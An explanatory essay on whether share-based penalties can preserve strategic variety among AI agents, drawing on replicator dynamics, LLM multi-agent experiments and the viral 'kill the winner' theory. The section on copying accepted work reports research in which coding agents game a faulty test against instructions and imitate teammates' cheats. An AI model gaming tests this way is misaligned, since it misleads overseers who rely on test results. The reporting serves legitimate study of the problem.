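# Can density-dependent checks keep populations of AI agents from collapsing to one strategy?

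## How one strategy takes over, and what a check must do to stop it

An AI agent is a program that pursues a task over many steps, such as booking travel, writing code or trading, with little human direction. Most agents today run on large language models, the systems behind chatbots, and they increasingly deal with one another as well as with people. A population of agents can lose its variety because agents copy what works, developers and users drop the versions that do worse, and agents with different names often run on the same model. In *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025), a survey of risks from interacting AI systems, Hammond, Chan and colleagues attribute this sharing of models to cost, since only well-funded organisations can afford to build leading models and there are therefore few to choose from.

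Ecologists face a related puzzle in explaining why the strongest competitor in a habitat often doesn't push out the rest. In some habitats, viruses, parasites or predators do more harm to a species as it becomes more common, which leaves room for weaker species. A density-dependent check similarly penalizes a strategy more as it becomes more common. Could the people who build or govern AI agents impose such a penalty, and would it preserve a variety of strategies?

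A strategy is a rule that determines how an agent acts in each situation. Two agents share a strategy if they act alike, even if they have different names or makers. A strategy's share, x, is the fraction of the population that uses it, and the dominant strategy is the one with the largest share. (In game theory, "dominant" instead describes a strategy that is best whatever others do.) A population has collapsed when nearly all agents use one strategy and no other strategy can grow from a small share. A population that is 98% A has therefore not collapsed if B's share is growing.

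### How a share grows

The usual model of such a population is the replicator equation. Hofbauer and Sigmund (2003), in *Evolutionary Game Dynamics*, set it out in one line: a strategy's share grows in proportion to how far its payoff exceeds the population's average. Write a for the payoff of strategy A and m for the average payoff. Then

dx/dt = x (a − m)

The left side is the speed at which A's share changes. The factor x is there because a strategy with more users has more agents to copy it from. If the only rival is B, with payoff b, the average is xa + (1 − x)b, and the equation becomes

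dx/dt = x (1 − x) (a − b)

Suppose strategy A has a payoff of 1.10, strategy B has a payoff of 1.00, and half the population uses each. A's payoff is 0.05 above the average of 1.05, so its share initially rises at 0.5 × 0.05, or 2.5 percentage points per unit of time. The ratio of A-users to B-users grows by about 10.5% in each unit, so A needs about 46 units to go from half of the population to 99%. If the gap were a tenth as large, A would still reach 99%, but it would take ten times as long.

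Hofbauer and Sigmund show that the same equation results without breeding if agents occasionally look at another agent at random and copy its strategy when it does better, with a probability proportional to the gain. Other copying rules change the speed, but with only two strategies they don't change where the population ends up, as long as agents drift towards whichever strategy does better.

Copying cannot bring back a strategy that nobody uses any more, because there is no one left to copy. Hofbauer and Sigmund contrast it with "best response" learning, in which agents work out the best reply to the current population themselves and can adopt a strategy nobody was using. A check can protect a rare strategy, but some other process has to introduce it.

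### When being common helps and when it hurts

In the example above, the payoffs stay at 1.10 and 1.00 whatever the strategies' shares, but payoffs often change with those shares. Under negative frequency dependence, a strategy does worse as its share rises, which protects rare strategies. *Negative frequency dependent selection unites ecology and evolution* (Christie and McNickle, 2023) gives the example of orchids that offer no nectar and have either yellow or purple flowers. Pollinators come to associate a common colour with a lack of nectar, so each colour does worse as it spreads.

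Under positive frequency dependence, by contrast, a strategy does better as its share rises, as with a shared standard or a habit that agents imitate because others have it. This speeds collapse and can make the result depend on history. Tarnita and Traulsen (2025), in *Reconciling ecology and evolutionary game theory*, describe coordination games, in which two strategies do worst when mixed together. Either one can take over, depending on the starting shares.

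A type's density is its absolute number, while its frequency is its share of the population. *Negative Frequency-Dependent Selection Is Frequently Confounding* (Brisson, 2018) documents how often biologists confuse the two. If a population contains only one type, that type's frequency stays at 100%, yet its growth slows as its numbers approach what the habitat can feed, so the slowdown is due to density alone. In a population of fixed size, a type's density and frequency rise and fall together, so x can stand for both.

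Brisson also distinguishes rarity from novelty. A host with a new defence against a parasite thrives because the parasite cannot yet beat that defence, and it would thrive just as well if a million such hosts arrived on the same day. Likewise, an AI agent with a strategy that its rivals have not learned to counter may take over, so its success while rare is not evidence that rarity protects it.

### Counting variety

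Two measures from ecology describe how varied a population is. The Simpson index is the sum of the squares of each strategy's share of the population. It equals the chance that two agents drawn at random use the same strategy, so a lower value means more variety. Economists use the same sum, called the Herfindahl–Hirschman index, to measure market concentration. For two strategies with shares of 75% and 25%, the index is 0.75² + 0.25² = 0.625. The second measure, the "effective number" of strategies, is one divided by the index, which here is 1.6.

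The Shannon index is the sum of each strategy's share times its natural logarithm, with the sign reversed. It measures how hard it is to guess a randomly chosen agent's strategy, so a higher value means more variety. For the same population, the index is −(0.75 ln 0.75 + 0.25 ln 0.25) = 0.56. Raising e to that power gives an effective number of 1.75 strategies.

The Simpson and Shannon measures can disagree because Shannon's gives more weight to rare strategies. Compare a population split evenly between two strategies with one where one strategy has 70% and three others have 10% each. The even split is more varied by Simpson's measure, with 2.0 effective strategies against 1.9, but less varied by Shannon's, with 2.0 against 2.6. Anyone who reports that variety has risen or fallen should say which measure they used.

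Both indices also require someone to sort the agents into strategies first, which takes judgement. *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (2026) argues that a claim that models agree "too much" depends on which models and questions are chosen for comparison, and on the baseline chosen for how often independent models would agree anyway. If two models both answer an easy question correctly, that is very little evidence that they are alike.

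### A check on two strategies

Return to A and B. Before any check A pays 1.10 and B pays 1.00. The payoff gap, written Δ, is 0.10. Now charge every agent a penalty of c times the share of its own strategy. An agent using A earns 1.10 − cx, and an agent using B earns 1.00 − c(1 − x). A's share stops moving when these are equal, which happens when 2cx = c + Δ, or

x* = 1/2 + Δ/(2c)

With c = 0.2, the balance point is 0.5 + 0.1/0.4 = 0.75. At that point the penalty takes 0.15 from A and 0.05 from B, so both earn 0.95. If A's share rises above 75%, A earns less than B and its share shrinks back; if it falls below 75%, A earns more and its share recovers. With c = 0.1 the formula gives 100%, and with any smaller c it gives more than 100%, which is impossible. In both cases A earns more than B for as long as any B remains, so A takes over the whole population. So B survives only if c exceeds Δ.

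| Penalty c | A's final share | Simpson index | Shannon index |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 or less | 100% | 1.000 | 0 |
| 0.12 | 92% | 0.847 | 0.287 |
| 0.20 | 75% | 0.625 | 0.562 |
| 0.50 | 60% | 0.520 | 0.673 |
| 1.00 | 55% | 0.505 | 0.688 |

A penalty smaller than the gap slows A's takeover but doesn't prevent it. In this model, A keeps at least half of the population however large c becomes. A check that works today can stop working when the leader improves. If a new version of A widens the gap to 0.25, the penalty of 0.2 that used to hold A at 75% no longer keeps B from dying out.

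Christie and McNickle state the same condition for living things. Two types can coexist only if each type's best result is better than the other's worst. B does best when it is rare, earning 1.00, and A does worst when it is everywhere, earning 1.10 − c. B's best exceeds A's worst only when c is above 0.10.

Without the check, every agent ends up with A and earns 1.10; with c = 0.2, every agent earns 0.95. Most of that loss is the penalty, which whoever collects it could return to the agents in equal parts. Adding the same amount to everyone's payoff leaves the replicator equation unchanged, so the shares would stay at 75% and 25%, and average earnings would rise to 1.075. The remaining loss of 0.025 arises because a quarter of the agents use a strategy that earns 0.10 less before the penalty.

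A penalty can also depend on how many agents use a strategy rather than on their share of the population. If each agent loses 0.0002 for every agent that uses the same strategy, then in a population of 1,000 this is the same as c = 0.2, and A settles at 75%. In a population of 500 it is the same as c = 0.1, and A takes over completely. This density-dependent penalty gets stronger as the population grows, while a frequency-dependent one, based on shares, does not. Tarnita and Traulsen make a more general version of this point when they warn against careless use of the replicator equation. If two types would grow at different rates even without meeting each other, and their total number is limited, their shares alone no longer determine the outcome, so a model has to track their numbers too.

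### Invasion when rare

A slow collapse looks like coexistence for a long time, so watching a population is a poor way to find out whether its variety will last. Ecologists instead test whether each type can grow when it is scarce and the others have settled. *Permanence via invasion graphs* traces this approach back to the ecologists MacArthur and Levins and states that two competitors coexist if each can grow when it is rare and the other is established.

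In the two-strategy model, the test requires two comparisons. When a few B-agents enter a population of A, they incur almost no penalty and earn 1.00, while the A-agents incur the full penalty and earn 1.10 − c. With c = 0.2, the A-agents earn 0.90, so B grows. A few A-agents in a population of B would earn 1.10 against the B-agents' 0.80, so both strategies pass. With c = 0.05, rare B-agents earn 1.00 against 1.05, so B fails the test even if a snapshot shows it at 40% of the population.

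With three or more strategies, passing the test does not guarantee coexistence. *A practical guide to characterising ecological coexistence* (Clark, Shoemaker and colleagues, 2025) calls it necessary but not sufficient, partly because removing one species may cause another to die out. In rock-paper-scissors, for example, if rock is removed, scissors drives out paper. Rock can then easily invade the population of pure scissors. The same goes for the other two strategies, so all three pass. Yet Hofbauer and Sigmund show that if a loss lowers a strategy's payoff more than a win raises it, the three shares swing in ever wider circles, and each strategy in turn falls closer to zero with every cycle. In an actual population, which is finite, one of them would sooner or later vanish.

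### When popularity pays

Agents often gain from doing what others do. A common message format, for instance, is worth more the more agents can read it. Add to the model a benefit of k times the share of an agent's own strategy. The benefit and the penalty now pull in opposite directions, and only the difference c − k counts:

x* = 1/2 + Δ/(2(c − k))

A rare B-agent still earns about 1.00, but the established A-agents now earn 1.10 + k − c, so B can grow only if the penalty c exceeds k + Δ. With k = 0.1, this threshold doubles from 0.1 to 0.2, and A takes over completely under the penalty that previously held it at 75%. Holding A at 75% now requires a penalty of 0.3.

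A large k can also let B win, although B is the worse strategy. If k is 0.3 and there is no penalty, A wins only if it starts with more than a third of the population. Below that, B wins, and a few agents who switch to A only hurt themselves. Trivedi, Jaques and colleagues (2026) worry about this kind of trap in *Solipsistic Superintelligence is Unlikely to be Cooperative*. They write that most coordination problems have several self-reinforcing outcomes, some better than others, and that once a society has tipped into a bad one, getting out may be costly or impossible.

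A check can free a population from a bad strategy without preserving any variety. With k = 0.3, a penalty above 0.2 lets a few A-agents spread through a population of B, but B survives alongside them only if the penalty exceeds 0.4. Between those values, the check replaces a population of all B with a better one of all A. That may be well worth having, but a diversity index measured afterwards would not show it, because the population still has only one strategy.

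### Is variety worth protecting?

The usual argument for variety is that it keeps one flaw from affecting every agent. Hammond and colleagues list shared failure modes, security holes and biases among the risks of running many agents on few models, and suggest diversifying the models as one remedy. *Exposing Vulnerability Monoculture Through Systemic Adversarial Robustness* (2026) attributes the danger to weaknesses that all members of the population share, even if no single member is especially weak. It adds that developers often train small models to imitate a large one, and that the small models can inherit its exploitable defects.

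Users have little reason to fix this themselves. Kleinberg and Raghavan formalized the problem in 2021. *Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026) summarizes their finding that a shared scoring rule may look best to each decision-maker and still leave society worse off than noisy, independent judges would, because everyone who uses the rule errs at once. The strongest argument for imposing a penalty from outside is that each agent that joins the majority adds a little to a risk that falls on others. The penalty c counts that added risk against the agent.

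Variety also helps a population adapt when conditions change. Suppose B's payoff becomes 1.10 and A's becomes 1.00, ignoring the penalty. If a check has kept B at 25%, B reaches a majority in about 11 units of time. If B has fallen to 0.1%, it takes about 69, and if B has disappeared, copying can never bring it back.

The protection a mixture gives depends on how different its members are. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that different models' errors correlate, more strongly when the models are larger or come from the same company, and concludes that using several models is no panacea. A rule that counted brands could therefore record plenty of variety in a population whose members all fail together.

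The case for uniformity is stronger than the comparison with blighted fields of identical potatoes suggests. In *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, Hedden and Raghavan (2026) refuse to condemn uniform decision-making on a quick analogy with agriculture. They doubt the common charge that a single algorithm raises the risk of the same people being shut out everywhere, and they find that considerations of personal agency count both for and against uniformity. Uniformity is even easier to defend for shared conventions. A check strong enough to overcome k would put a quarter of drivers on the other side of the road, which benefits nobody.

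The disagreement is about how many agents must fail to cause a disaster. Suppose that any given design has a 1% chance of hiding a dangerous flaw. If a hundred agents share one design, there is a 99% chance that all of them are safe and a 1% chance that all of them are dangerous. If they have a hundred independent designs, they will practically never all fail together, but there is a 63% chance that at least one is dangerous. The expected number of dangerous agents is one in both cases. Variety is therefore far safer if a disaster takes many simultaneous failures, while uniformity is safer if one rogue agent is enough.

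Trivedi and colleagues address a similar objection, that many interacting actors can race to the bottom, collude or deadlock, and are harder to oversee than one well-aligned system. They answer that a single system will still interact with other adaptive actors once it is in use, and that it has no backup to catch the error if its alignment is subtly wrong. But they grant that decentralisation alone guarantees nothing.

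The hardest case for a check is a behaviour that is plainly better and safer than its rival. Suppose A is refusing to help with a break-in and B is helping. The model doesn't account for why A is popular, so a penalty of 0.2 holds A at 75% and keeps a quarter of the agents helping burglars. The designer of a check therefore has to decide beforehand which differences deserve protection, and exempt the rest from the penalty.

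## What populations of language-model agents do when nothing checks them

In experiments, populations of language-model agents have drifted strongly towards one way of behaving, because agents copied whatever strategy succeeded, followed a teammate's example or were alike from the start. Few of these experiments ran long enough to show collapse in the strict sense. None of them added a penalty that grows with a strategy's share and compared the result with an unpenalized population, so they show the size of the problem but don't test whether such a penalty would fix it. Where agents compete for a scarce resource, the rules already penalize them for doing what others do, and the results are still often bad.

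### Copying what pays

*Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents* (Willis, Zhao et al., 2026) simulated 512 users who each chose an AI model (Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite or GPT-5.4 Mini) and gave it one of two attitudes, "Selfish" or "Collective", which set whose interests it served. For each of the six combinations and each game, the model wrote 512 strategies in plain English and turned each one into a short program. The programs then played without further calls to the model, which made games with hundreds of players feasible.

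The games last 20 rounds. In each round an agent either cooperates or acts in its own interest, knowing only how many others cooperated in the previous round. In the public goods game, each agent keeps one unit or puts it into a pot, which is doubled and shared equally. In the collective risk game, everyone receives two units if at least half the group contributes, and agents that didn't contribute also keep their own unit. In the common pool game, agents harvest a stock that regrows unless they take too much.

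Each generation of the simulation has four steps:

1. The assistants play four games each in random groups, of 4 agents in one set of runs and of 64 in another. Each user's total becomes a score between 0 and 1.
2. Each user looks at one other user at random and adopts that user's model and attitude with probability 1/(1 + e^−d), where d is the other user's score minus their own.
3. Each user's model has a 0.25% chance of changing at random, and so does each user's attitude.
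4. Users whose setting has changed draw a new program from the 512 written for that setting.

Copying is noisy: a user copies an equally successful peer 50% of the time and a peer who scores 0.1 higher only 52.5% of the time. Small differences in success take many generations to have an effect, so the simulation ran for 2,000. The table shows averages over the last 100 generations of 100 runs. Welfare is scaled from 0%, the lowest total payoff the group could earn, to 100%, the highest.

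| Game | Group size | Users on Selfish | Most common setting | Welfare |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public goods | 4 | 60% | Gemini Selfish, 27% | 65% |
| Public goods | 64 | 89% | GPT Selfish, 65% | 4% |
| Collective risk | 4 | 82% | GPT Selfish, 38% | 57% |
| Collective risk | 64 | 91% | GPT Selfish, 80% | 23% |
| Common pool | 4 | 44% | Gemini Collective, 43% | 91% |
| Common pool | 64 | 81% | Claude Selfish, 38% | 15% |

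Group size matters because a contributor's share of the benefit shrinks as the group grows. In the public goods game, a contributor in a group of 4 gets back half of the unit it gave. In a group of 64 it gets back a thirty-second, so it loses 0.97 of a unit every round. Small groups also sometimes consist entirely of Collective assistants. These groups do very well, and other users copy them.

That 0.97 is the payoff gap Δ between always free-riding and always contributing. By the condition c > Δ, when everyone free-rides, a share-based penalty would have to take more than 0.97 of a unit per round from each free-rider, which is nearly all of the one unit each earns.

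The settings also make the population look more varied than it was. In the public goods game, the welfare score equals the fraction of choices that were contributions. With groups of 64, 11% of users still had Collective assistants, but only 4% of choices were contributions. Many Collective programs contribute only if enough others do, so among free-riders they free-ride too. If agents that act alike share a strategy, this population was close to collapsing to one strategy.

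One strategy can also nearly take over without reducing welfare. Willis and colleagues repeated the simulation with users four times as sensitive to differences in score. In the common pool game with groups of 4, Gemini Selfish reached 87% of users, and welfare rose to 94%, because Gemini's Selfish programs manage the stock well in small groups. But in large groups playing the collective risk game, GPT Selfish reached 93%, and welfare stayed at 24%. When users were instead a quarter as sensitive, selfish settings still held between 64% and 77% of the population in groups of 64.

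These users have no brand loyalty and can switch freely, and the models are small and run with little reasoning, so the exact shares shouldn't be taken as forecasts. Willis and colleagues suggest reputations, communication or limits on agents' actions as remedies, but tested none of them.

### Copying what got accepted

Agents may also copy each other without comparing payoffs. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) studied cheating on a programming task in 17 experiments with 20,111 agents, most of them copies of the model GPT-5.6 Luna. Each agent got a problem with a set of visible tests, one of which required a wrong answer, so correct code always failed. The instructions prohibited bypassing the tests or writing code for particular test inputs, and required agents to stop and explain if they could not finish the task as specified. An agent cheated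 if it made the faulty test pass anyway.

When agents worked alone, 7% cheated. Vaid then put agents into teams with a shared file listing the code each teammate had submitted in the previous round and whether the system had accepted it. Among agents whose file contained an accepted cheat, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those whose file contained only honest work.

In the first round, 33% of team members cheated, even though the file was still empty and nobody had planted a cheat. A follow-up experiment traced this to one sentence in the team's instructions, which said that the system accepts code that passes the visible tests. Of the agents working alone who read that sentence, 30 of 68 cheated, compared with 4 of 68 team members who did not see it.

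A further experiment varied the number of accepted cheats in the file:

| Model | No accepted cheat | One | Three |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 44% | 96% | 100% |
| GPT-4.1 | 9% | 86% | 94% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 17% | 58% | 68% |

This is positive frequency dependence because the next agent is more likely to adopt a cheat when more of its teammates cheat. The benefit of cheating doesn't rise, since a cheat passes the test however many teammates cheat, but the growing chance of adoption speeds up a takeover just as a rising benefit would.

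A penalty based on share would be weakest when cheating was spreading fastest. For GPT-4.1, the first example of cheating accounts for 77 of the 85 percentage points of increase between no examples and three. A lone cheater in a team of 16 has a share of 6%, so a penalty of c times the share would be at 6% of its full strength. Nobody wants to keep cheating at a stable 25% either, so a flat penalty or a better test suits it more.

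Many agents copied cheats even after they had been rejected. Copying fell from 96% to 68% when a note was added to the file that an audit had reversed the acceptance. In another experiment, an AI reviewer read the code and approved only 1 of 172 cheats, yet 59 of the 172 agents who then saw them cheated too. Vaid suggests that agents copy cheats because the "accepted" label works as permission and because the file supplies working code for a test that honest code can't pass. A penalty counters the permission but leaves the code in the file. Vaid proposes running hidden tests before anything is accepted, and leaves open whether deleting rejected cheats from the file would stop the copying.

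Results from larger populations are less alarming. Vaid built 12 networks of 256 agents in which each agent saw the code of six neighbours without labels, and planted one agent that cheated every round. Cheating rose from 11% of agents to 30% in three rounds. Agents with a cheating neighbour cheated 44% of the time, and the rest 2%. That comparison is weaker evidence than the team experiments because, apart from the planted agent, Vaid did not assign cheating neighbours at random. When 64 planted honest agents posted warnings about the faulty test, cheating reached only 12%. The warnings came from a fixed number of agents and did not increase as cheating spread, so they were not a density-dependent check.

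Then the agents moved on to a second problem, and all 3,055 of them followed the rule. In a separate experiment, agents that had seen an accepted cheat and were still in the same conversation cheated again on a new problem 70% of the time, compared with 32% for agents that had started with an empty file. Fresh agents that received only their predecessors' notes cheated 39% of the time. The habit seems to depend mostly on what agents can currently read, so clearing that text may reverse a spread that would be permanent in a population of genes. The danger grows if agents share a lasting memory, or if developers train new models on accepted work.

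Models also differ. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases in which it saw an accepted cheat. Vaid cautions that the ranking may depend on the setting, since Hu and colleagues found in 2026 that the earlier Claude Opus 4.7 copied such cheats far more often than GPT-5.5. Every network contained only GPT-5.6 Luna, so whether a mixture of models would slow the contagion remains untested.

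### Alike before they meet

Agents can make the same mistakes without seeing each other's work. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* compared pairs of models on questions that both got wrong. On a leaderboard of 71 models, where each question has three wrong answers, pairs chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% by chance. On another leaderboard of 349 models, where questions usually have ten options, they did so 42% of the time, compared with 13% by chance.

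The same work simulated a job market in which each firm interviews its top quarter of applicants. If 20 firms ranked applicants at random, about 0.3% of applicants would get no interview. When each firm used a randomly chosen language model, about 20% got none.

More recent figures are higher still. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that models that failed a question picked the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%, although for 98.4% of the questions at least one model gave the right answer. If 15 independent voters were each right only 75% of the time, their majority would be right about 98% of the time. Gradient Institute's *Scaling Sameness* points out that shared errors are hard to notice in practice because a group of agents making the same mistake looks exactly like a group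 confirming a correct answer.

Some of this agreement may come from the questions rather than the models. *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* re-analysed one of these leaderboards and a version of the other with a statistical model that allows some questions to be harder than others. Much of the excess agreement vanished, and some pairs of models went from strongly alike to slightly unlike. But this correction can also hide real similarity between models. When the paper compared only OpenAI's models, they appeared unrelated, and the resemblance emerged as it added other companies' models. A blind spot that every model shares looks like a hard question, because the only evidence that a question is hard is that the models get it wrong. Either one is equally bad for a vote between agents, but replacing some of the models fixes only a shared blind spot.

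Questions without a right answer avoid this difficulty but raise another. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) gave 100 open-ended requests, such as writing a motto or a metaphor, to more than 70 models. They converted each response into a list of numbers representing its meaning and measured how similar the lists were. The average similarity between two different models ranged from 71% to 82%, depending on the pair.

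Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, object that two answers to the same request will be close on this scale even if they express different ideas. Between 20% and 32% of such pairs passed the original study's similarity threshold of 0.8. The original study's pairs passed it two to three times as often, so part of the effect remains. They also note that nobody had collected human answers for comparison, and they found that changing the prompt reliably made responses more varied. They don't dispute that models produce some answers much more often than others, and in their own sample 80.5% of the metaphors about time involved a river.

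Parikh (2026), in *The One-Word Census*, counts identical words instead of using the similarity scale. Parikh asked 105 models to name one member of each of 96 categories, such as trees. In 28 categories, a single answer made up at least 80% of responses, which means an effective number of at most 1.6 answers by Simpson's measure. When asked just to pick a word, the models chose "serendipity" 46% of the time. Parikh had comparable answers from people for 20 categories, and the models' answers were more concentrated in 18 of them. This is the best evidence so far that models are more alike than people are, though it concerns trivial choices.

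Agents that are alike in one respect can still differ in others. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Monoculture* (2026) finds that using AI can standardize programmers' conventions while the algorithms they choose stay varied.

None of these measurements involved agents competing, so they describe where a population starts but can't show one strategy displacing another. A penalty may just push agents that would all have given the same answer towards the same alternative. There is some sign of this in Parikh's data, where models that avoid the most common answer mostly choose the same second one.

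### When crowding is costly

Some situations penalize conformity on their own. In *Emergence of Cooperation and Organization in an Evolutionary Game*, Challet and Zhang reduced them to the minority game, in which players independently choose one of two sides and those on the less popular side win. According to the survey *Complex Systems* (2011), the game simplifies the El Farol problem, which the economist Brian Arthur named after a bar in Santa Fe. Going to the bar is worthwhile only if it isn't too crowded, so any rule for predicting the crowd fails once everyone uses it.

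This is pure negative frequency dependence, yet the players may do badly. *Evolution in Minority Games I. Games with a Fixed Strategy Space* explains that more players win when the numbers on each side swing less, because the typical minority is then larger. In part of the game's range, however, the players' strategies contain no information that helps predict the next minority.

*Do LLMs Beat Nash?* (2026) had copies of one language model play games with each other. The copies did well when both gained from choosing the same action but badly when they had to choose different ones, because they reasoned identically and neither had a reason to be the one that yielded.

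Johnson (2026), in *Increasing intelligence in AI agents can worsen collective outcomes*, applied the idea to seven agents that repeatedly decide whether to use a resource with room for C of them, such as electric cars sharing charging points. Each agent ran a very small language model of up to 410 million parameters, from the GPT-2, Pythia and OPT families. The model read the recent numbers of users and predicted the next one. A separate program, which knew C, turned the prediction into f, the forecast probability that there would be room. The agent then tried to use the resource with probability

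pf + (1 − p)(1 − f)

The agent's disposition is p. If the forecast gives a 20% chance of room, an agent with p = 1 follows it and tries 20% of the time, while an agent with p = 0 does the opposite and tries 80% of the time. In the conditions with learning, agents adjusted p based on their results, but the models themselves never changed.

When the resource had room for four of the seven agents, populations that combined mixed models with learning overloaded it less often than simpler populations did, and with room for five or more, their overload was close to zero. With room for three or fewer, they overloaded it heavily, and Johnson concludes that variety and learning both make scarcity more dangerous. Letting agents also sense and join groups with a similar disposition reduced overload by 11.9 percentage points when there was room for two. The agents typically split into blocs of three,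 three and one. A bloc that moves together adds the square of its size to the swings in demand, so these blocs add 9 + 9 + 1 = 19, whereas all seven moving together would add 49.

The conclusion that variety hurts under scarcity is weaker than it looks. The "identical" models condition, which did best under scarcity, contained no language models. Johnson calculated what would happen if each agent tried with probability C/7, a rule that overloads the resource in 32% of rounds at C = 2. Following this rule requires knowing both the capacity and the number of agents, and the other agents knew neither. The comparison therefore can't separate the effect of variety from the effect of lacking that knowledge. The other uniform condition, identical models that learn, was also a calculation, and it did worst under scarcity, so variety helped compared with that condition.

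The penalty for crowding failed to prevent overload partly because of how the payoffs work. If demand stays within capacity, the users score +1 and those who held back score −1. If it exceeds capacity, the signs switch. At C = 1, a safe round with one user has one winner and six losers, while an overload with two users has five winners and two losers. Neither of the two users can gain by backing out, since demand would then be within capacity and holding back would lose. An overload is therefore as stable as a safe round and has far more winners. At C = 3, the best safe round and the smallest overload have three winners each, and from C = 4 upwards the safe round has more. Mixed models with learning also began to outperform the simpler populations at C = 4, although Johnson attributes the change to whether the blocs fit within capacity. At C = 1, with groups, the resource was overloaded in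 91.5% of rounds, while agents who followed their forecasts won 84.2% of the time, mostly by staying out of a crowd they could predict.

Payoffs can't fully explain overload, because it also occurs where it brings no overall benefit. In *Three AI-agents walk into a bar*, Mori and Johnson (2026) ran the game with commercial models, using four agents and a resource with room for two. Larger models such as GPT-4 Turbo and Claude Sonnet 4.5 overloaded the resource in 72.5% of rounds and smaller ones in 53.8%, compared with 31.25% for agents that flip a coin. The runs also differed in the personalities assigned in the prompts and the amount of randomness added, so the gap between large and small models may have other causes, and newer models may behave differently. Mori and Johnson attribute the overload to agents reasoning alike from the same history and therefore acting at the same moment.

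Their most useful result for designing a check comes from groups of three agents sharing a resource with room for one. The prompt told all three that they liked to do the opposite of most people. In trying to be in the minority, they reasoned their way to the same side and overloaded the resource in 70% of rounds, more than the 50% that coin flips would produce.

A share-based penalty can fail in the same way. In the two-strategy model with c = 0.2, A settles at 75% if agents switch gradually, but if they all switch at once to whichever strategy just did better, the population alternates between all A and all B. Neither experiment removed the penalty for crowding or varied its size, so they don't show how much worse the agents would have done without it. The results do suggest that a check works only if agents respond at different times or partly at random.

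## Viruses that attack the most successful bacteria

Marine bacteria face the kind of check that those experiments left out, and biologists have compared what happens with and without it. Fuhrman and Schwalbach report in *Viral Influence on Aquatic Bacterial Communities* (2003) that a litre of seawater holds about ten billion viruses, 10 to 20 times the number of bacteria. Most of these viruses are probably phages, which infect bacteria. A phage copies itself inside a cell until the cell bursts and releases the copies. Viruses cause 10% to 50% of bacterial deaths in the sea.

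The theory that viruses also keep bacteria varied began with a question the ecologist G. E. Hutchinson asked in 1961 about why so many species of plankton, the small drifting organisms of open water, coexist on the same few nutrients. If two species depend on the same scarce nutrient, the better competitor should crowd out the other, just as strategy A crowds out B in the replicator equation.

Thingstad and Lignell (1997), in *Theoretical models for the control of bacterial growth rate*, proposed that predators limit the total number of bacteria while viruses determine how many kinds there are. Thingstad (2000), in *Elements of a theory for the mechanisms controlling abundance*, wrote that viruses "kill the winner", which became the theory's name. Most viruses can infect only certain hosts, which they meet by drifting into them. As a strain of bacteria becomes common, its viruses reach hosts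 sooner, and each infection releases many more viruses that attack the same strain. Most viruses of a rare strain decay before they meet a host.

### Where the extra growth goes

Xue and Goldenfeld (2017), in *Coevolution Maintains Diversity in the Stochastic “Kill the Winner” Model*, reduced the theory to its core, in which each strain has its own virus. Write B for the density of a strain, V for the density of its virus and T for the density of all the bacteria together. Then

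dB/dt = B (b − eT − pV)

dV/dt = V (βpB − d)

In the first equation, b is the strain's growth rate, eT is its loss to competition and pV is its loss to the virus. In the second, each virus kills hosts at rate pB, each kill adds β viruses, and viruses decay at rate d. Xue and Goldenfeld's example has ten strains, with growth rates from 0.75 to 1.20. For all ten, e = 0.1, p = 2, β = 10 and d = 0.5.

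A virus's numbers hold steady when βpB equals d, which means that

B = d/(βp) = 0.5/(10 × 2) = 0.025

The growth rate b doesn't appear in this formula, so every strain settles at the same density however fast it grows. The ten strains have a total density of 0.25, so each loses 0.1 × 0.25 = 0.025 to competition. The first equation then gives the density of each virus as V = (b − 0.025)/2.

| Growth rate b | Density of the strain | Density of its virus | Loss to the virus, pV |
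|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 (slowest) | 0.025 | 0.3625 | 0.725 |
| 1.00 | 0.025 | 0.4875 | 0.975 |
| 1.20 (fastest) | 0.025 | 0.5875 | 1.175 |

A fast strain's extra growth only increases the number of viruses that attack it. If the fastest strain doubled its growth rate to 2.40, its density would still be 0.025, but its virus would become about twice as common.

The penalty in the two-strategy model was weaker because c was fixed, so the better strategy always kept more than half the population. Here the penalty rises while a strain is above 0.025 and falls while it is below, until it exactly cancels the strain's advantage. Engineers call this integral control, and cruise control uses it to hold a car's speed on a hill without measuring the slope. Someone using it for AI agents would keep raising the penalty on a strategy while its share was above a target, and would not need to know the payoff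 gap Δ in advance.

The "winner" can mean the most common strain or the fastest-growing one. Being common exposes a strain to more viral attack only while the population is out of balance. Once the ten strains have settled, they are equally common, and their losses depend on how fast they grow. The fastest-growing strain then loses bacteria to its virus 1.6 times as quickly as the slowest.

Equal densities also require equally effective viruses. If one strain's virus infected cells half as readily (p = 1), that strain would settle at 0.05 and make up 18% of the bacteria instead of 10%. In this theory, a strain becomes common by resisting its virus, and growing faster doesn't help.

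Viruses that maintain variety can also reduce the total population. Without viruses, the fastest strain would displace the others and reach a density of 1.20/0.1 = 12, whereas with viruses all ten strains together reach 0.25. But this simplified model leaves out predators. In two of the four classes of model that Thingstad and Lignell examined, viruses did not change the total number of bacteria. How much the check reduces the population therefore depends on what else limits it.

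### Swings and chance extinctions

The densities take a long time to settle. Suppose a strain has doubled from 0.025 to 0.05. Its viruses start to multiply, but at first they take about 1.4 units of time to double, and the strain keeps growing in the meantime. When the strain has fallen back to 0.025, its viruses are most numerous, so it keeps falling. It can recover only after the surplus viruses have decayed. With Xue and Goldenfeld's numbers, these swings repeat about every 8 units of time for the fastest strain and every 10 for the slowest, and they take about 550 units to shrink by half.

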